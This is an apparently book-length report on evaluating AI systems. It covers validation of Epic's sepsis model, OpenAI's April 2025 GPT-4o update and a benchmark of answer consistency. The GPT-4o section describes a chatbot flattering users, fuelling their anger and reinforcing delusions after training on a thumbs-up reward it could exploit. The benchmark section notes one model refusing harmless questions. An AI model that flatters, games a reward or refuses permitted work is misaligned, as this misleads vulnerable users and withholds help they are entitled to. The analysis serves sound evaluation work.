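The third proposed cause is that the model transferred badly between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients tend to have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, so it is harder to tell which of them have it.

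All three causes probably contributed. When other researchers tested version 1 against a definition based on diagnosis codes, they got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, which suggests that the definition mattered. Wong and colleagues later used a single definition at four health systems and got AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, so results also varied by hospital. The evidence on timing is the strongest, because the fall from 87% to 53% happened within one hospital and one set of patients. In any case, a hospital that read Epic's figure in 2018 could not tell whether its own result would be close to 0.84 or close to guessing.

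### Version 2 in four health systems

For version 2, Epic replaced the original formula with a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition under which a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens markedly around the time clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics for a suspected infection. Hospitals can now fine-tune the model on data from their own past patients before switching it on.

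Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. All four sites had fine-tuned the model. The researchers collected scores as the model produced them, starting when each site put it into use, and excluded scores from after sepsis began. Version 1 ran silently for comparison. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 0.60. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag.

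| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis incidence among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Evaluations per true case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

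Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2. Three of the four sites matched or beat that range, and Michigan fell just short. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. It still performed reasonably well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for patients who may have sepsis), with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

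Because the alerts were live, they may have influenced these results. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help a patient qualify as a sepsis case, so the alerts could partly create the cases that count as correct predictions. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which is reassuring. Dutta and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran a locally trained version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores, and got an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters under the same definition.

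Their results are less reassuring about timing. The AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first culture or antibiotics, but their version of Sepsis-3 defined onset as the first culture or antibiotics, so this restriction could hardly have changed much. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped to 0.75. Wong's team saw no such drop with lactate, perhaps because the two teams restricted the data differently. Version 2's performance may still depend partly on clinicians already suspecting sepsis, though clearly much less than version 1's did.

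The AUROC also leaves some patients out. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70% means the model gave a usable early warning for only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Because Sepsis-3 requires cultures and antibiotics, none of these figures include patients whose sepsis went untreated.

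### Why most alerts are false

At Michigan the model had an AUROC of 0.82, but its positive predictive value was 13%, so only about one in eight flagged patients developed sepsis. A high AUROC can coexist with a low positive predictive value because sepsis is rare.

Take 10,000 encounters at Michigan. Sepsis develops in 4.1% of them, or 410. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model flags 246 of these patients and misses 164. The other 9,590 patients don't develop sepsis, but with a specificity of 0.83 the model flags 17% of them anyway, about 1,630 people. Writing $b$ for the base rate, as in the Amsterdam case,

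$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1-\text{specificity})(1-b)} = \frac{0.60 \times 0.041}{0.60 \times 0.041 + 0.17 \times 0.959} \approx 0.13.$$

If the model kept the same sensitivity but flagged only 2.6% of patients without sepsis instead of 17%, half of the patients it flagged would have sepsis.

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. It measures how often a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, so it doesn't reflect that patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 23 to 1 at Michigan. A hospital can therefore have a higher AUROC than another but a larger share of false alarms among its alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, yet only 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, where the AUROC was 0.85. Sepsis was more than three times as common among Oregon's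 patients. If it had been as common at MetroHealth, and MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about half of its flagged patients would have had sepsis.

An AUROC can also be high because many patients without sepsis are easy to tell from those with it. At Mass General Brigham, two-thirds of encounters ended with the emergency department sending the patient home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. Easy comparisons may also help explain why version 2 scored highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

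The alerts still have some value, because an alert at Michigan roughly triples a patient's estimated risk of sepsis, from 4% to 13%. That seems a good enough reason for a nurse to check the patient, but it is a poor reason to start antibiotics without that check. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis, was 98% at Michigan. That is only slightly better than assuming that no patient would develop sepsis, which would have been right for 96% of the patients tested there.

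According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's internal validation of version 2 had already found a positive predictive value of 0.14 to 0.20 at 60% sensitivity, close to what the independent researchers found later. Raising the threshold helps, but at Mass General Brigham the positive predictive value never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

Hospitals that relied on version 1's score were relying on a wrong number. Version 2's score was largely accurate, but hospitals that rely on it still have to deal with several false alarms for every real case.

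### Counting patients and counting alerts

The 13% figure counts each patient once, but the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also judged each score separately, by whether sepsis began within the next four hours. The positive predictive value was then 2% to 4%, and staff would need between 24 evaluations (at Emory) and 69 (at Michigan) to find one true case. The range was 21 to 35 evaluations over 12 hours and 4 to 8 over the whole stay.

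The four-hour figures are harsh because a warning that comes ten hours early counts as false, and a patient who stays above the threshold adds another reading every 15 minutes. Few hospitals would ask staff to respond to each reading. Still, a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to get worse, and the four-hour figures are more relevant to that question than the AUROC.

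Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even wider gap between the two ways of counting. They ran version 2 silently, without local fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine network near Boston. Counting each hospitalisation once gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

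Their explanation is that the usual method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the hours just before onset, which requires knowing when the onset will be and leaves out earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also go home much sooner, after a median of under five hours at Tufts, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis, so the model has less time to raise a false alarm about them.

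Wong's team got a much higher AUROC for individual scores, 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Local fine-tuning may account for part of the difference. The Tufts method was also stricter because it compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so a model could not score better just because sepsis tends to start soon after arrival. A hospital that plans to interrupt its staff with repeated alerts should want to see both results, although neither is the true accuracy of version 2.

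### The fairness audit

Wong and colleagues also checked version 2 for fairness by comparing sepsis rates, typical scores and AUROC across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Sepsis was more common among older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients, and the model's performance closely followed each group's sepsis rate. Beyond that, they found no major sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity affected how well the model worked.

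This is a good result, but the AUROC doesn't show who gets the false alarms, which was the measure Amsterdam had cared about most. The Tufts study breaks them down by age and race. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis and less than 1% of those under 34. It flagged 15% of White patients without sepsis and 6% of Black patients without it. But it caught only 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34, compared with 67% among those over 69, although the younger group had just 54 cases.

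These gaps show that a model can pass an audit of AUROC and still have very different error rates across age groups. A geriatric ward would get many more false alarms than the hospital average, and staff treating young adults would be unwise to be reassured by a low score. The gaps don't prove that the model is unfair, because sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, and a model that ignored this would be worse.

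### What hospitals can do about it

The main recommendation in nearly all of these studies is local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before relying on it. As the table shows, hospitals can need very different alert thresholds. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while Emory needed 37 to catch the same share. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2. That would have missed more than 40% of cases at Michigan, and at Emory it would have caught more than 60% but with more false alarms than a threshold of 37. Hospitals can discover such differences before anyone gets hurt by validating the model with its alerts hidden, as Mass General Brigham did.

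Even a careful local test can go out of date. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports how many alerts version 1 produced around the arrival of COVID-19. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right because the remaining patients were sicker. Nurses still had to deal with them during a pandemic. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained, which required somebody with the authority to turn them off.

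The second common remedy is alert silencing, in which the first alert for a patient suppresses further alerts for a set period. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour silencing period substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts were no more reliable. The researchers suggest that hospitals also use bedside checks by nurses or short team meetings to sort true alarms from false ones.

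The Tufts results raise a more serious doubt about silencing. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, so alerts are muted when a second one would have been useful. The Tufts hospitals used the general version of the model, so the effect may be smaller with a fine-tuned one. Hospitals that silence alerts should at least count how many sepsis cases begin during the silent hours, to check whether they are losing useful warnings along with the false alarms.

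### Whether patients do better

A model with many false alarms could still save lives if staff respond well to it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth in 2019, three years before version 2 existed. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care alone or with a sepsis flag in the record and a notice to the department's pharmacist. MetroHealth confirmed in a press release that the tool was Epic's. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and spent a median of 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Overall use of antibiotics and fluids did not differ between the groups, which is some evidence that the alerts did not cause overtreatment.

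The trial was fairly small and took place at one hospital, and nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the pharmacist. It does suggest that a mediocre model can help when the alert reaches someone whose job is to act on it.

Other evidence is weaker. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the model, but it only compared the periods before and after, and it describes its result as hypothesis-generating. Dutta and colleagues point out that a hospital looking for sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if treatment doesn't improve. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts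 than without them, but it covered many kinds of alert, so it supports sepsis alerts in general more than Epic's.

None of the three studies measured whether version 2 helped patients live longer or get treatment sooner. Wong's and Dutta's teams both call for research on this. A randomised trial like MetroHealth's, run with version 2 in several hospitals, would be the obvious way to test whether the better score helps patients.

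## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a fault no test was measuring

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and agree with almost anything they proposed. OpenAI's tests before release did not measure flattery, whereas Amsterdam had measured bias before its pilot and Epic had measured how well its model predicted sepsis. The update scored well and the users who tried it liked it, but OpenAI started to withdraw it four days after the rollout began.

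### What sycophancy is

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear rather than to the evidence. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean overview of the research, distinguishes giving way on facts from social sycophancy, which means approving of whatever users do and however they see themselves. Social sycophancy is harder to test for because a question about someone's marriage or business plan has no reference answer to check against. The April update showed a lot of social sycophancy. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the idea had potential.

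OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the incident, reports that the model did worse than flatter users. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance on the chatbot and risky behaviour.

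### How OpenAI tested an update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, staff often tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model and then ran four kinds of check on it:

- Offline evaluations gave the model fixed sets of questions to measure its maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model to see whether its behaviour felt right. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.
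- Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Models that might be at the frontier got further tests for dangerous abilities, and outside experts tried to break them.
- Small A/B tests gave the new model to a few users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the chatbot.

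OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. A tester's unease about a model's personality was one consideration among many. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) estimates that the whole process produced hundreds of signals.

### How good changes made a bad model

After training a language model on a large body of text, OpenAI trains it further through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, which are scored using several reward signals, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and the weight on each one affects how the model behaves.

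The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

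A small example shows how two harmless changes can do this. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers are invented. Let $M$ be the main reward for an answer, $T$ the reward from thumbs and $w$ the weight on thumbs, so that the total is

$$R = (1-w)M + wT.$$

Suppose a frank answer has $M = 0.8$ and $T = 0.5$, and a flattering one has $M = 0.6$ and $T = 0.9$. The first change raises $w$ from 0 to 0.25. The second, elsewhere in training, makes the main reward slightly more lenient, which raises the flattering answer's $M$ from 0.6 to 0.7.

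| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward only | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Lenient main reward only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both changes | 0.725 | 0.75 |

The frank answer wins under either change alone but loses when the two are combined, so testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem. Ten changes produce 45 pairs to check and over a thousand possible combinations. The alternative is to test the combined model, as OpenAI did, but that works only if a test measures the behaviour that changed.

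Lambert suspects that the thumbs reward was too easy for the model to exploit. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as happens with thumbs ratings. OpenAI found that memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that the company would have to invent users with all sorts of histories to test for this, and could never cover them all.

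### Good scores against a bad feeling

The fullest account of the decision from outside OpenAI is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers built many versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

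Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Three employees said the tone team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI said some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion in the channel never became a formal finding. OpenAI had to weigh good scores and happy users against a few experts' impressions, and had no sycophancy evaluation to settle the matter. It launched HH because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

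The A/B test deserved less weight than it got. In an A/B test, similar groups of users get different versions, so a difference in their behaviour is good evidence that the version caused it. OpenAI's result probably did show that users liked HH, but ratings and return visits can go up whether a chatbot helps people or flatters them. The test also wasn't independent of the training, since OpenAI had rewarded the model for getting thumbs up and then counted thumbs up as a sign of success.

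Research on whether people reward flattery is mixed. Lee describes an experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a small effect in the other direction among 1,500 participants. They rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale than an ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

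Differences between the experiments may explain this. The *Science* study concerned personal conflicts and compared the flattering AI with one prompted to avoid flattery, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann studied economic decisions and used an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, as the baseline. Perhaps people like some flattery but tire of more. If so, a company can't tell from a good A/B result whether its chatbot flatters people enough to hurt them.

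A small A/B test is also bad at detecting rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 people would include about seven of them, and even if the new model seriously harmed all seven, the averages would barely change.

### How fast OpenAI reversed the update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away, and staff spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback. Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

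The rollback was fast for a product with 500 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It was possible because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. But four days is long enough for a very large number of conversations, and a rollback cannot undo advice that somebody has already followed.

The fault came to light quickly mainly because it was so obvious that users posted jokes about it. OpenAI had already missed a milder form, or at least had not acted on it. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

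The March version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI described GG's responses as "more balanced", but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the sycophancy that HH had added, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

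The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how much of the harm the chatbot caused, and HH wasn't live long enough to account for most of them. But the cases suggest the milder fault, which lasted for months, may have mattered more than the one OpenAI reversed in days.

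### A missing test or an unavoidable risk?

This case arguably has little to do with residual risk, because OpenAI simply forgot a test. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy".

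A small test could have detected the sycophancy. If HH flattered the user in one answer in ten, 30 suitable questions would have produced at least one example about 96% of the time. The pharmacy firm in the earlier example needed millions of questions because dangerous answers were rare, whereas sycophancy in HH was common.

The reply is that any finite list of tests leaves something out and OpenAI could hardly have foreseen how its changes would interact. Adler himself asks what a sycophancy test would have shown. GG was already sycophantic, so HH might have looked only somewhat worse in comparison, and someone would still have had to decide how much worse was too much.

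A test can also measure something other than the product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and fringe science with two OpenAI models. They used both the ChatGPT interface and the API, which programmers use to connect to the models and most automated tests rely on. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. Its successor, GPT-5, showed more in the chat interface, but the difference was smaller. Evaluators who used only the API would have overstated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

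The reply is right about tests in general but doesn't excuse this launch. OpenAI had already written down that sycophancy was unwanted, but had no measurement of it. Under Srivastava's rule for recording residual risk, OpenAI should have recorded that it had too little evidence to give a bound for sycophancy, which might have made the good scores look less reassuring. Most of this risk was avoidable, but better testing would not have removed the risk from faults that nobody at OpenAI had yet imagined. For those, the company would still have depended on its expert testers and on monitoring after release.

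Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers, who had noticed something. Lambert is more sympathetic to OpenAI, since relying on a vague impression feels risky when every number looks good. One incident can't show how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine, so giving them a veto might stop many good releases. Without giving them a veto, OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while someone turned their complaint into a set of questions and ran both versions on them.

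### What OpenAI promised and what changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

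The evaluation appeared within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August, reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users.

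The offline result has the same weakness as the thumbs ratings because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so it trained the model to do well on much the same thing it then measured. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, argues that such training may eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. The figures from real traffic are better evidence because the questions came from users, though a grader that misses subtle flattery would miss it there too.

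In an independent study of the chat interface by Kirgis and colleagues, human graders found three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, so the improvement was real. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn, and it flattered the simulated user more often than it pushed back. The scenarios were meant to be difficult and the two graders agreed only moderately, so these figures aren't estimates for ordinary conversations. A sycophancy score may also not stay accurate for long, because GPT-5's behaviour through one API endpoint went from about ten times more harmful than helpful in August 2025 to roughly the opposite in October.

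OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to report on smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of 15 August 2025 with the version launched on 3 October, and introduces evaluations of emotional reliance, among others. The company also published safety reports for updates in August 2026 (*GPT-5.6 August Updates*) and October 2026 (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*).

It is hard to tell whether sycophancy now counts in OpenAI's release decisions. The safety, health and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for mental health, hallucination and deception, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it, or cover it under another heading. But without a regularly published score, outsiders can't follow the trend from one model to the next. Even a published score wouldn't show whether a bad result would have stopped a launch.

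There is little sign that sycophancy is declining across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. A Stanford study, summarised by Губайловский for a Russian news site in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappear, on average 16 months after researchers first describe them, but that sycophancy had grown. The two studies may disagree because the first measures the balance of arguments in a first reply and the second measures a tendency to agree with users. Neither contradicts the fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which concerns one company's default model.

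Averages can also hide where the problem is worst. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*).

Commercial pressure may work against further improvement. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that they had lost something warm and understanding. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman quickly agreed to bring the old model back. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

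## Reliability scores of general-purpose models: one right answer and repeated right answers

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, but every large developer tests whether its models answer questions correctly, and the best models now do very well on these tests. Most of the tests measure how often a model is right when asked each question once. But a product gets similar questions thousands of times a day, in slightly different words, and may need several right answers in a row to finish one job.

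Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, all at Google, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 86% when they had to get a whole set of related answers right.

### How the researchers chose the questions

The researchers started from posts on X and Reddit in which people shared silly mistakes by AI models. They sorted the mistakes into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or reading text in a picture, and wrote new questions for each skill. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A question had to be easy to explain, need no expertise and make a failure look absurd.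 At least one of five existing models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

For each question, the team then wrote four close variants that tested the same skill at the same difficulty but changed names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. At least one model had to get each variant wrong. This gave 315 families of five questions. Four people tried the original question in each family without a calculator or web search, and the team dropped the family if more than one of them got it wrong. The team removed another 115 families for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults, and cut one variant from each of the rest. That left 136 families of four questions, and 58% of these families use pictures.

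People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that remained, which is lower than the best models' score. The exam therefore shows that the models still make mistakes on questions most people can answer in about a minute, but not that people are more accurate than the models.

### Scoring consistency

Each model answered each question six times, without tools, and another model marked the answers. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the accuracy on a single try is $c/6$. The consistency score for one question is the probability that four answers picked at random from the six are all right:

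$$\text{consistency} = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A question's score is 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, and it estimates the chance that the model gets all of 16 answers right, four for each question. The headline figure is the average over all 136 families.

Suppose a model answers three of the four questions in a family correctly all six times, and the fourth correctly five times out of six. It has 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%, but the family's score is only 1/3.

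The first five rows below are the five best models, and the others show how the scores spread out further down.

| Model | Right on one try | Same question right four times | Whole family right (16 of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
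| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between models on one try become large when the models have to be right repeatedly. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the last. Part of the gap comes from Opus refusing to answer some harmless questions, which counted as failures. Without the refusals, its family score would have been about 67%.

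Scores also depend on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers. The scores above come from each model's highest tested level. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on one try fell by only 3 points, to 94.9%, but its family score fell by 18, to 74.3%. A deployer that chose the cheaper setting and checked only the usual accuracy score might think it had lost very little.

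### Errors in reading pictures

About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and no human panel validated them. However, a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

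More reasoning does little to reduce errors on visual tasks. When Kelly's team cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the model's family score dropped by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Presumably the model misreads the picture at the start and then reasons from the misreading.

People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones, so a tester's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where a model needs testing. The nine best models got the whole family right 83% to 97% of the time on text but 64% to 89% with a picture. If the pharmacy assistant from the earlier example accepted photographs of medicine labels, its makers would therefore need a separate score for photographs.

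### The ceiling and the floor

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can sometimes do, and hide its floor, the simple things it should never get wrong. As evidence, they report that all 18 models almost always got at least one answer right in a family of questions. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got all 16 right only 19% of the time, got at least one right 99% of the time. The models mostly have the skill but don't apply it every time.

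The argument is sound, but the size of the gap partly results from how it is measured. Any person or model that sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to get at least one of 16 answers right than all 16, and the gap would grow with more tries. If people made random slips at the rate found in the exam, they would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, even answering each just once. The team did not test people on the variants or ask them any question twice, so there is no human consistency score to compare with the models'.

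A bigger limitation is that the questions came from known failures, so the average shortfall of 14% among the best models probably overstates how often they fail on everyday questions. It helps that the researchers wrote the questions to catch older models and finished collecting them before 16 of the 18 tested models came out. But the tested models' answers still influenced the final selection, because the researchers used them to check for faulty questions and to choose which variant to cut from each family. If they found no fault in any variant, they cut one that models usually got right, which made the exam harder. The selection can also hide risk, because the exam has no questions chosen to find weaknesses that a new model has but older ones didn't.

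### Ten steps in a row

Consistency matters most when a product has to do several things in sequence. Suppose a job has ten steps, each succeeds 97% of the time, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job. The chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74,$$

so about a quarter of the jobs fail. For the whole job to succeed 97% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

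Errors are often correlated, meaning a failure at one step makes a failure at another more or less likely. With ten steps that each succeed 97% of the time, the chance that a job finishes without errors can be anything from 70%, if each step fails on a different 3% of jobs, to 97%, if every step fails on the same 3%. The average is 0.3 failed steps per job in both cases. Positive correlation concentrates the same number of errors in fewer jobs, so more jobs finish without errors and those that fail have more errors each.

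Errors on the exam were strongly correlated across repeats of the same question but only weakly correlated across variants. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have got 16 answers out of 16 right about 70% of the time. Its actual score was 92%, mostly because its errors were concentrated on about 11 of the 544 questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. For Gemini 4 Carbon, treating the four questions in a family as independent predicts a family score of 77.4%, and the actual score was 80.5%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a model that repeats the same step ten times should beat 74%, while a model that does ten different things should score close to 74%.

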